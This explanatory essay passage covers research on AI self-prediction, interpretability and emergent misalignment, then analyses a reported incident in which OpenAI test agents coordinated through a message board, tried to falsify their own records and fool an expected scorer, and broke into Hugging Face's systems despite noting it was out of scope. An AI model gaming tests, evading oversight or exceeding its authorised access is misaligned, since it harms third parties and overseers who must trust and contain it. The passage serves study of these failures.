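It would be much simpler to ask a model what it will do. In the table above, models did slightly worse than guessing when they predicted the effects of their own future training, which is discouraging, though that is a hard task. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested an easier one, in which models predicted their present behaviour.

The researchers used nine tests and 12 model versions from six companies. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each school or university subject. The researchers asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

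| Basis of the prediction | Correlation, averaged over tests and models |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given its own past results | 0.19 |
| A different model, given the same past results | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
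| Other models, each on itself, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models, with no questions asked | 0.53 |

So other models' answers about themselves were a better guide to a model's behaviour than its own answers were. Part of that advantage may come from averaging, which cancels out some of the random errors in individual answers. But averaging can't explain why a model did at least as well when asked about AI agents in general as when asked about itself. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have learned a general theory of how AI assistants behave and have very little knowledge of their own peculiarities. The largest and newest models had no better self-knowledge than the others.

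The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that, on tests where a high rate is harmful, they estimated their own rate about 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. A model's assurance that it would never do something is therefore weak evidence, and biased towards understating the risk to a buyer.

The researchers also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. A person who studies a hand-coded program does not have this problem, because reading the program does not change it.

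### Reading the internals

If a model can't report what it will do, researchers may be able to find out by examining its internal workings, an approach called *interpretability*. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic-persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the data was bad, but their behavioural tests detected no misalignment until the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A company that monitored the feature could have stopped training well before users noticed anything.

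That is an early warning rather than a prediction from the design, because someone has to train the model before looking inside it. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that finding an unknown fault would be harder.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activity as it read the test questions, before it had seen any bad data, and used this to predict how badly it would later do on particular questions. Nadaf found that the first training step predicted fairly well how answers to different questions would shift over the next 375 steps (a correlation of nearly 0.8). Most of this correlation came from some questions being easier to shift than others, whatever the training data, so the first step is a better guide to where the damage will show than to whether there will be any.

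The larger hope was to understand networks completely, as an engineer understands a calculator. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that Anthropic's team had moved from this aim to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into ordinary text has gone better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

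Two of the leading groups have therefore given up, at least for now, on the kind of knowledge assumed in step 3. Their partial tools, such as persona vectors, are still useful, in roughly the way that a doctor can detect a fever without knowing everything that goes on in the body.

### Good lessons that spread

Training on narrow good behaviour might improve a model, just as training on a narrow fault can corrupt it. Wang and colleagues found that 35 short training steps on secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. Training on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, worked almost as well.

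After such repairs, a model may pass its tests and still be misaligned in situations nobody has tried. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which general tests no longer detected the misalignment after later training on good data, but it came back when a question resembled the original training.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on the blackmail problem described in the coffee-robot case. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three invented situations that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training the model on thousands of similar situations in which an AI resists the temptation lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the training data also explained the values behind the decision, the rate fell to 3%.

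In a quite different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so the model itself is never in a tempting situation. Training on this dataset matched the best result from the tempting situations with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and did better on a broader set of checks. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19%.

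The researchers favour the explanation, raised earlier, that Claude was completing a story and behaving as AIs do in fiction. Misconduct was more frequent when they gave the AI in the test a name other than Claude. This explanation led them to try the stories about well-behaved AIs mentioned earlier, which helped although they were not about blackmail. This is good evidence for the character account, because the remedy would otherwise seem far-fetched.

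Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that what a model learns from fine-tuning can also depend on its earlier training. Two models received identical fine-tuning but ended up with different values, because they had first trained on different documents about how they were meant to behave. In Betley's experiment, changing the request changed what the model learned from nearly the same code. Here the whole fine-tuning dataset was the same, so nobody could have predicted the difference from that dataset alone.

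Lindsey writes, however, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The modest drop from 22% to 15% is an example. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

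### Is it still a surprise?

The insecure-code result would surprise few specialists today. An engineer who finds a few thousand pieces of bad advice in a training set now has good reason to fear broad misbehaviour, several ways to estimate it, and a remedy to try that takes little effort. The experts who failed to predict the result lacked experience, some of which researchers gained in less than two years.

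Researchers have mostly learned about this one effect. They can predict how often a model will give unsafe advice about home repairs from how often it gives unsafe advice about medicine, but they have no general rule for how far a new lesson will spread. Bad behaviour learned from code has spread to politics, while careful training against blackmail has sometimes barely carried over to other cases of blackmail. More than a year after Betley's paper, Kutasov and colleagues repeatedly describe their successes as surprising.

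Someone also has to choose what a forecasting system should predict. Chen and colleagues' system estimates the risk of 16 faults that people had already named. They suggest testing whether it can flag a dataset that leads to some other kind of misbehaviour, but they have not yet done so. Such a system could have greatly helped Betley's group in 2024, but only if someone had thought to check whether training a model on insecure code would make it praise dictators.

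## The Hugging Face break-in, where agents did what no one had asked

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than a million AI models for others to use. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

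The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Most were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators used other AI agents for much of the work. They warn that the agents reading the transcripts made mistakes, and that the model behind those agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the break-in.

### The test and the message board

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

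Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw gave no access to the flag. ExploitGym's makers estimated that 30 to 40% were impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model had ever solved.

From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

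On July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents fetching software from the same internal store, and it found a way to leave messages there asking them for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. About 1,200 eventually joined in, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have handed in the flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to get past the check they expected.

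The agents split into teams. Some tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, some tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and others tried to find out how the scoring worked. Several experiments required an agent willing to ruin its own chance of passing, and agents volunteered or gave in to pressure from others. One that still had a very large budget wrote "Sacrifice rational" after hesitating over the loss.

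This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the software store, and they targeted Hugging Face because it might have records showing how the scorer worked. They got in using login details that people had left exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. By the afternoon of July 11, about 700 agents had joined the attack. They took control of parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

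Early on July 12, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and connected it with Hugging Face a day later.

### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 cited an interest in the scorer, 89 cited an interest in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 cited a wish to help other agents. Learning about the scorer was the main reason for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records was the main reason for about 30.

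OpenAI, by contrast, says the agents were looking for solutions to copy. The investigators' version fits better with the fact that many agents were already sure their tasks had no solution. But the investigators did not have time to check the sorting in detail, and the two motives are hard to separate.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another admitted that the attack was out of scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon joined in the attack.

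A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and should be avoided. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to data, on the grounds that this would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. No agent tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found at most six that considered it.

### What OpenAI had already seen

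OpenAI expected the agents to stay inside their test environments. It had given them the software store so that they could install what they needed without going online. By July it had several reasons to doubt that this would keep them inside.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent had a spreadsheet task that it could not do without the internet. It tried to get online through the software store and failed. |
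| May 12–13 | An agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and began to write their own. |
| May 26 | Agents got online through the store. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access. |
| June 26–27 | Agents working on ExploitGym took over the store. A security alert led staff to the message board, but they decided not to stop the test. |
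| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents crashed the store. OpenAI discovered the takeover, repaired the weaknesses it had found and erased the message board. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests. |

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not see the significance of the message board at the time. But the staff who handled the June alert knew about the board and were in a position to recommend stopping the test.

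The company also reviewed its training records and found that training had encouraged such behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but its tools couldn't set the time. The agent explored the machine, gained full control of it and changed the time, and it received a reward for doing so.

No honest attempt at an impossible task can succeed, so every attempt that earns a reward must have broken the rules. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts at such a task. In 990 of them, they try the intended method and fail. In the other ten, they probe the machine for a way round the task, and two of those attempts succeed. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever led to the two successes. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks but says that it cannot catch all of them in training on this scale. It found that agents probed systems they were not supposed to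 touch more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model.

Someone could have predicted this much from the design, without watching any agent, knowing only that training rewards success and that some tasks have no permitted solution. Similarly, the makers of the boat-racing agent could have foreseen the problem by looking at the points available in the lagoon.

### A confluence of events?

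OpenAI says the break-in resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It says the test contained impossible tasks, the models kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal.

The three things were connected, although the word "confluence" suggests that they happened to coincide. The impossible tasks were a large part of the reason why agents went looking for another way, and those that searched for long enough tended to find the message board. In OpenAI's figures, only 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. Multiplying three small probabilities, as if they were independent, would have given far too low an estimate of the risk.

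The number of agents matters too. If only one agent in 10,000 would start a message board when it got stuck, a trial with 100 agents would have about a 1% chance of revealing this. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one starts a board is 86%, and one board is enough because the other agents only have to find it. OpenAI did not need this calculation to expect message boards, since its agents had already built them in May and June.

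But nobody could have predicted the details, such as that one agent would come to direct much of the work, that others would sacrifice their own results, or that they would invent signatures to prove who had written a message. Defense One (2026) reported that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, described the incident as "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases in which agents did something unintended. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators also wrote that they were surprised by what they found.

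The break-in therefore shows the difference between predicting a general kind of behaviour and predicting an exact act. By July 7, OpenAI had good reason to expect that some agents with impossible tasks would try to escape and would cooperate if they could. It may even have had some reason to worry about Hugging Face in particular, because agents in May had used other people's exposed login details there. But it had no way to foresee what happened over the next four days.

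Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best engineers still did not know how to prevent one. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in and other incidents. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*).

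The case relies on a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI officials told the state that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and deceiving the public. The state has yet to prove these allegations, and the testing incidents would have to predate the attack to help show that it was foreseeable.

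OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem and that the suit concerns something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That may be a fair response to the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it does little to rebut the charge that the attack was foreseeable, because a danger that every company in an industry knows about is easier to foresee than a new one.

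California has to show only that OpenAI should have expected harm of this general kind, and the best evidence for that is what earlier agents had done. Its claim therefore doesn't depend on what anyone could work out from a program, although it sounds like step 3 of the four-step argument. Similarly, the owner of a dog that has twice got out and chased sheep knows enough to mend the fence, even without knowing when the dog will next escape or which sheep it will chase.

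### Whose goal was it?

The agents had a goal in the behavioural sense. They began with hundreds of different tasks, and when one way of passing seemed blocked, they looked for another. Knowing that they were trying to pass helps predict most of what they did.

There is also better evidence that these agents represented a goal than there was for the CoinRun agent. They wrote down what they were trying to achieve, compared ways of achieving it and acted on the comparison. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produces its behaviour, and no one has tested these agents by changing an internal encoding of the goal. But the text probably had something to do with the behaviour, since plans that agents wrote one day guided the work of hundreds of others the next.

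The agents' mistake about the scorer shows that Dennett's intentional stance can succeed even when the machine's information is wrong. Someone who knew how OpenAI's scoring worked, but not what the agents had read, would have expected them to hand in their flags on the first night. To predict the days of elaborate deception, one has to suppose that they were trying to pass and believed the scorer was stricter than it was.

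It also fails to account for the agents' reasoning, in which they discussed their cheating openly. A scorer that read whole transcripts could have seen this, so an agent that wanted to hide its cheating should have hidden its reasoning too, but the agents showed no interest in doing so. Wijk and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the models' design. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, so they may never have learned to take account of who reads it. A forecaster would have done best to use both kinds of information.

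Samuel would have called passing the test OpenAI's goal, and everything else a subsidiary intention derived from it. The case for this is strong, because OpenAI set the tests and trained the models to succeed at tasks, and the agents' interest in Hugging Face's records makes sense only as a means of passing. But OpenAI wanted the agents to use a particular flaw, and told them so. Unlike Wiener's bottle factory, which ruined its owner by following an instruction, these agents broke one. They tried to pass by any route, which nobody had asked them to do but which training had sometimes rewarded.

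The agents' help for one another is even harder to derive from their instructions. When an agent ruined its own test so that others could cheat at theirs, it served neither its own task nor any purpose of OpenAI's. Some of these agents thought they had little left to lose, because they had already seen a flag they should not have seen and expected to fail for it. Having little to lose does not explain why they helped the others. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over from training in which agents work as a team through an official tool and do better by cooperating. If so, it resembles the behaviour of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which went on collecting keys that were no longer useful.

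So the agents pursued at least one aim that people had not set and that was not a means to anything people had set. Whether that aim was the agents' own depends on what it takes to have a purpose of one's own, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Did the agents go rogue?

Newspapers widely described the agents as "rogue". The statistician Olle Häggström takes a similar view in *Going rogue*, calling the incident the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching dangerous levels of intelligence and agency. The evidence for his view is that the agents recognised a limit, wrote that they were crossing it and carried on for days without human help.

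In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use, which tell a model to stay within bounds. The tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. Palisade saw a similar drop when it told models to allow a shutdown. OpenAI's result suggests that the agents' aim depended heavily on the situation, since one would expect a deep and settled aim to survive a change of wording. However, OpenAI has an interest in this result, and a rare tendency can still matter when a company runs tens of thousands of agents.

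Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue that the idea of a rogue AI is contradictory, because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to handle anything in the real world but too stupid to notice when carrying out a command has become absurd. People whose plans keep failing can step back and ask whether the plan makes sense, and by doing so they make it their own and become responsible for it. Archer and Suhendra call language models "plot extenders", which continue a story that earlier text began and cannot question the story itself.

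Much of the evidence fits this account. An agent that could step back might have reported that its task was impossible and stopped. Hardly any of the agents considered telling a person, and "peers doing it" is what someone going along with a story would say. Archer and Suhendra do not conclude that such systems are safe.

The account explains the agents that held back less well. One looked at what the others were doing, judged it malicious and stayed out. Archer and Suhendra could say that this agent was extending a different plot, in which a well-behaved assistant resists temptation. But then their theory fits an agent that joins and an agent that refuses equally well, so it doesn't help predict which an agent will do. To guess how a plot will continue, a reader also has to know what its characters want. The theory is therefore compatible with the view that the agents had goals in the behavioural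 and represented senses, although Archer and Suhendra deny that the goals were the agents' own.

The contradiction is also less clear than they suggest. People who are brilliant at technical work sometimes pursue foolish plans for years. A machine could likewise be very good at breaking into computers and bad at considering whether it should, and the transcripts show roughly that.

### Human decisions

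In September 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an article arguing that human decisions, not rogue AI, caused the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's report contains plenty of evidence for this view. People chose to switch off the safeguards, give all the agents access to one store, and launch tens of thousands of them on a test with impossible tasks. They also let the June test continue after the alert and restarted the tests on July 7. A different decision at almost any of these points would probably have prevented the break-in.

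AI safety experts said much the same in July. Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American, "You're building the AI. You have to be able to contain it." Stephen Casper said the test did not seem well isolated or monitored.

Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further. He writes that the agents were not "cheating" or "hacking", but had too few restrictions and followed a logical path to an outside server. He is right that they had too few restrictions, but that doesn't explain why 700 agents took this path. A path is logical only as a way to achieve some aim, so Higgins's own description relies on the agents having had one. He also leaves out that many of them recorded that the attack went beyond what they were allowed to do.

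The human decisions explain why the agents were able to get out, and the agents' aims explain what they did once they could. A company that improved its security without addressing those aims would be surprised by what its agents tried next, while adjusting only the training would leave the security gaps open. OpenAI says it is now working on both security and training.

### Does talk of goals protect the company?

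The writer Eryk Salvaggio objects to the effects of such talk rather than its accuracy. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, uses Dennett's distinction between the intentional stance and the design stance. He often finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, but he objects to people in the AI industry who think no other question is worth asking. He argues that blaming the model draws attention away from its designers and leads governments to regulate a dangerous product instead of the company that made it. The law professor Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, similarly warned that self-serving hype about the incident was steering regulators towards the wrong remedies.

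Salvaggio is just as critical of people who use only the design stance and treat a language model as completely predictable. He writes that designers do not control every output, but they decide the range of possible outputs and the conditions under which a model may act. His position is close to what the evidence in this case supports.

He exaggerates, however, when he says that the industry rejects the design stance outright. OpenAI's report traces the agents' behaviour to particular rewards, faulty tasks and lax settings, and much of the case against the company comes from that report. Phrases such as "rare and unexpected confluence" justify the worry more, because they make it sound as if no one was responsible for the incident. But that phrase doesn't credit the agents with any goals, and a company can make excuses whether it talks about goals or about design.

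The reaction to the break-in also counts against the idea that talk of goals excuses companies. In August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states were demanding answers. The statement describes an AI model that gained unauthorised access to several networks, and it blames OpenAI for releasing that model without reasonable controls. It evidently treats these claims as compatible. So did Platformer, a technology newsletter, when it dismissed the theory that the attack was a marketing stunt by pointing out that OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for days.

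There is no conflict, because more than one party can be responsible. The dog in the earlier example wants to chase sheep, and its owner does not want it to. People still hold the owner responsible, and they can ask the owner to pay for the sheep without first proving that the dog was a mere mechanism. The same is true of an employer whose staff break the law to meet a sales target. In both cases, responsibility depends on what the owner or employer knew, or should have known, and what they could have done about it.

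An agent's goals can even increase its makers' responsibility for what it does. OpenAI's models reliably looked for ways round any obstacle to a pass, so the company could have prepared for that behaviour. If they had behaved at random, it could have argued that nobody could prepare for what they would do. Denying that the agents had goals therefore means giving up one of the best reasons for saying that OpenAI should have known better.

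How much OpenAI is to blame depends on what it had seen at the time. On May 8, when a single agent tried and failed to get online, OpenAI could reasonably have called it a surprise. By July 7 it had seen agents get online, exchange messages and take over the software store, and it started the tests again. Others, such as the people who left their login details exposed, may also bear some responsibility, but they had not seen any of this.

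## Dennett's survival robot, and when a purpose is the machine's own

If the philosopher John Searle was right, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no aims. In 2014 Searle reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warns of machines far cleverer than people. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes his reason for finding the warning unrealistic: "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations". He accepted that people could program robots to kill, but not that computers could set out to kill on their own. Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (2014) quotes another passage, in which Searle also denies that such machines have autonomy or agency.

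### Searle's denial

The better known of Searle's two main arguments is the *Chinese room*, from 1980. Somebody who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. Notes in Chinese come in, and the person looks up the shapes and copies out the replies the book prescribes. People outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the person inside understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer also only matches shapes, so running a program is never enough for understanding. Critics reply that the person is only one part of a system, and the whole system might understand Chinese.

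Searle regarded the brain as a machine and held that another machine could think if it had the same causal powers, according to his summary in the MIT Open Learning Library.

Searle later argued that a machine's computation is like money, which exists only because people treat certain things as money, and unlike mountains, which exist whatever people think about them. Preston explains in a conference paper that computation involves symbols, and that nothing in physics makes a state a symbol until somebody gives it that role. A calculator's display supports this, since its lit segments mean 7 only to people who read them that way.

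The argument is less convincing for a machine that acts. A boiler controlled by a thermostat heats the room whether or not anyone reads the stored 20 as a temperature, and changing that number changes how warm the room gets. In another paper from the same conference, White reports that a critic, Endicott, found none of Searle's arguments against computational theories of the mind convincing.

Even if Searle was right about what a desire is, his reassurance doesn't follow, because Hugging Face lost private code to systems that, on his view, had no desires.

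### The coin slot that moved to Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, rejects the distinction Searle draws between people and their machines. *Intentionality* is the way a thought or a map is about something. According to the view Dennett attacks, a map has only *derived* intentionality, because its makers and users give it its meaning, whereas human thoughts have *original* intentionality, which they get from nobody. Defenders of this view say the same about goals, so they consider a chess computer's goal of winning only borrowed.

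Dennett begins with a vending machine that accepts American quarters. It also accepts metal slugs of the right size and weight. People call this a mistake only because the designers wanted a quarter detector. Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where it also accepts certain quarter-balboa coins because they are so similar. If a local drinks company chose it for that reason, it has become a quarter-balboa detector, and accepting an American quarter is now the mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

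Searle's side would agree, since it regards talk of a vending machine's mistakes as a metaphor. Dennett, controversially, treats living things the same way. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its eye could be said to have wrongly signalled a fly or correctly signalled a small dark moving thing. Dennett would choose between these descriptions by asking what the eye evolved to do. If the answer supports both equally well, he thinks there is no further fact to find, and he says the same about human thoughts.

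### A robot built to guard a sleeper

Dennett then imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century. The only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401, long after anyone who might look after it has died. The capsule could stay in one place with a good supply of energy, but somebody might build a motorway there. So the sleeper designs a robot that carries the capsule around, finds energy and keeps out of danger.

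The sleeper cannot give the robot instructions on the way. The robot has to plan for conditions its designer could not foresee, and it may have to compete for energy and water with other robots on similar missions. It will need to judge when to cooperate with them. It will set itself lesser goals, much like Samuel's "subsidiary intentions". Some of these may take a century, and some may be bad for the sleeper. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission.

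The intentional stance would work well on this robot. A traveller who met it in 2200 and didn't know about the capsule could predict much of what it did by assuming that it wanted energy and safety. The traveller's predictions would fail only where the robot's safety conflicted with the sleeper's, for example in a fire that the robot could escape by dropping the capsule.

On the view that Dennett opposes, the robot only behaves as if it had purposes, because it is an artefact that somebody made to protect a sleeper. He replies with a comparison taken from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who described living bodies as survival machines for their genes:

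1. Something built to serve another's interests has only derived purposes, however cleverly it plans.
2. Natural selection built human beings to preserve their genes.
3. So human beings have only derived purposes.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 1 or find an important difference between people and the robot. Dennett accepts the conclusion but adds that derived purposes can be real, and that people can set their genes' interests aside. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls that he was astonished when philosophers dismissed the comparison as too radical, although nobody disputed the biology.

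### Does the comparison hold?

The robot's aims can belong to the sleeper because the sleeper has aims, but genes don't want anything, and no one designed human beings. Dennett raises this difficulty himself and answers that natural selection can favour a design for a reason without representing that reason. Hearts, for example, spread because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. He therefore thinks that purposes existed in nature before there were minds to think about them.

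This explains how purposes could arise without a designer, but it doesn't show that people's purposes belong to natural selection. The robot's goals might belong to the person asleep inside it, whereas people have no one inside them who could own their goals instead.

The fact that nobody else has a goal isn't enough to make it a machine's own, though. Nobody wanted the CoinRun agent to run past the coin to the end of the level, yet few people would say that such a simple program had a goal of its own.

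Searle would probably reply differently. He could say that a power's origin does not determine whether a thing has it. An artificial heart really pumps, even though engineers made it for a patient's benefit. The Hedgehog Review explains that Searle contrasted such a heart with a computer model of one, which pumps nothing. Similarly, evolution gave brains the power to want things, and their wants are real whatever brains evolved to do. On this view, the survival robot is like the computer model. It lacks purposes because it only runs a program, not because someone designed it.

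That is a good defence, but it relies entirely on the Chinese room argument to show that the robot lacks the power in question. It also does not support step 4, the claim that a machine's goals belong to the people who programmed it. If Searle replies in this way, he and Dennett agree that the origin of a goal does not by itself determine whose goal it is.

### Could learning make the difference?

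The philosopher Fred Dretske suggested to Dennett that people could build a machine that *acquired* original intentionality, though not one that had it from the start. In his view, the engineers would have assigned the meaning of whatever they put into the survival robot, but what it then learned from its surroundings could have a meaning of its own.

Dennett thinks Dretske's account fails, partly because of an objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On that account, a state can be mistaken only once learning has fixed its meaning, so there has to be a moment when learning ends and mistakes become possible. Fodor asked whether anything marks that moment, and in an animal's life there is no such point.

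The CoinRun agent had one, because its weights stayed the same after training. But its learning history did not settle what it was aiming at, so the researchers had to test it on altered levels to find out more. Dennett would approve, since he thinks what a thing can do is a better guide to its function than how people made it.

He also objects that evolution is a kind of trial and error. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. If a few years of learning can give meaning to an animal's inner states, he argues, a long history of selection should be able to as well.

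### Shea's two kinds of purpose

In *Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own*, published in *Mind & Language*, Shea rejects both Searle's denial and Dennett's comparison. He holds that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, which only have effects. But he thinks these purposes come from outside and differ in kind from organisms' own purposes. He argues that in nature, purposes arise in synergy with goal-directed behaviour, and that present AI systems lack this synergy even when they pursue goals that nobody intended.

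That last claim sounds odd when applied to the CoinRun agent, since nobody imposed the goal of running past the coin. Dennett's coin slot helps explain it. A slot that accepts slugs is a quarter detector that sometimes makes errors, and collecting slugs has not become a purpose of its own. One could likewise describe the CoinRun agent as built to get coins but bad at it when the coin is moved.

This description does not help predict where the agent will go. The way to predict that is to look at what the agent reliably does, regardless of what it was for. A purpose in Shea's sense can therefore differ from a goal in the behavioural sense, and a machine can have the wrong goal without having a purpose of its own.

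Likewise, if the survival robot deserted the sleeper because another robot persuaded it to, it would be pursuing a goal that its designer never wanted. For Shea, that alone would not make the purpose its own. But he does not think that having purposes of one's own requires biology, so he could allow that a machine that began by serving the sleeper might later develop some. He already sees "tiny hints" of this in AI systems. He writes that developers could decide not to go further in that direction and keep AI as an increasingly powerful tool.

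Cochrane relies more heavily on biology, arguing in his article for Information Age that living beings can generate their own goals because their mental activity grows out of the constant work of rebuilding their bodies and staying alive. Suppose the survival robot makes its own spare parts and has replaced every part of itself by 2300. It would then be doing something very like what Cochrane describes. He could answer that it does so only because someone designed it that way, but then the important difference is who started the process, and Dennett's comparison with genes applies again.

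### Agency by degrees

In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea argues that having goals is not enough for agency, because a system's goals can undermine one another. For example, a person at a buffet may want both to eat a lot and to keep the respect of friends, and needs a fairly stable way of weighing the two.

Suppose the survival robot spends 10 units of energy moving from a flood plain to a hill because the hill is safer. The next day it goes back because it can gain 6 units there. Each decision served one of its goals, but together they left it no safer and 4 units worse off. If it keeps doing this, it will run out of energy.

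Accounts like Dennett's automatically rule out too much inconsistency among a system's goals, because an observer can credit a system with goals only if its behaviour forms a fairly coherent pattern. An account that looks for representations inside the system doesn't rule this out, since two real goals may conflict. Shea therefore wants to add to such an account mechanisms that keep goals consistent, which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. He thinks these mechanisms become more necessary as a system's planning becomes more complex. He doesn't ask for perfect consistency, and notes that people are often inconsistent too.

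Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, divides agency into five dimensions, so that one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. Applied to two of the machines discussed here, his definitions give roughly these results:

| Dimension | What it involves | CoinRun agent | Survival robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations and, at a higher level, comparing the value of outcomes | Low | High |
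| Autonomy | Acting without a prompt, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Mixed: it learned its behaviour, but stopped learning after training | High, if it keeps learning |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without a person's help | Low: it acts only in a game | High |
| Planning | Taking steps that pay off only later | Low | High |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons that one can reflect on | None | Probably high, since Dennett's robot can examine and comment on its own states |

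Dung denies that a pocket calculator has any goals. It does not keep seeking or maintaining any state, so he thinks that calling correct answers its goal does not help anyone predict it. Like Dennett, he does attribute goals to chess programs.

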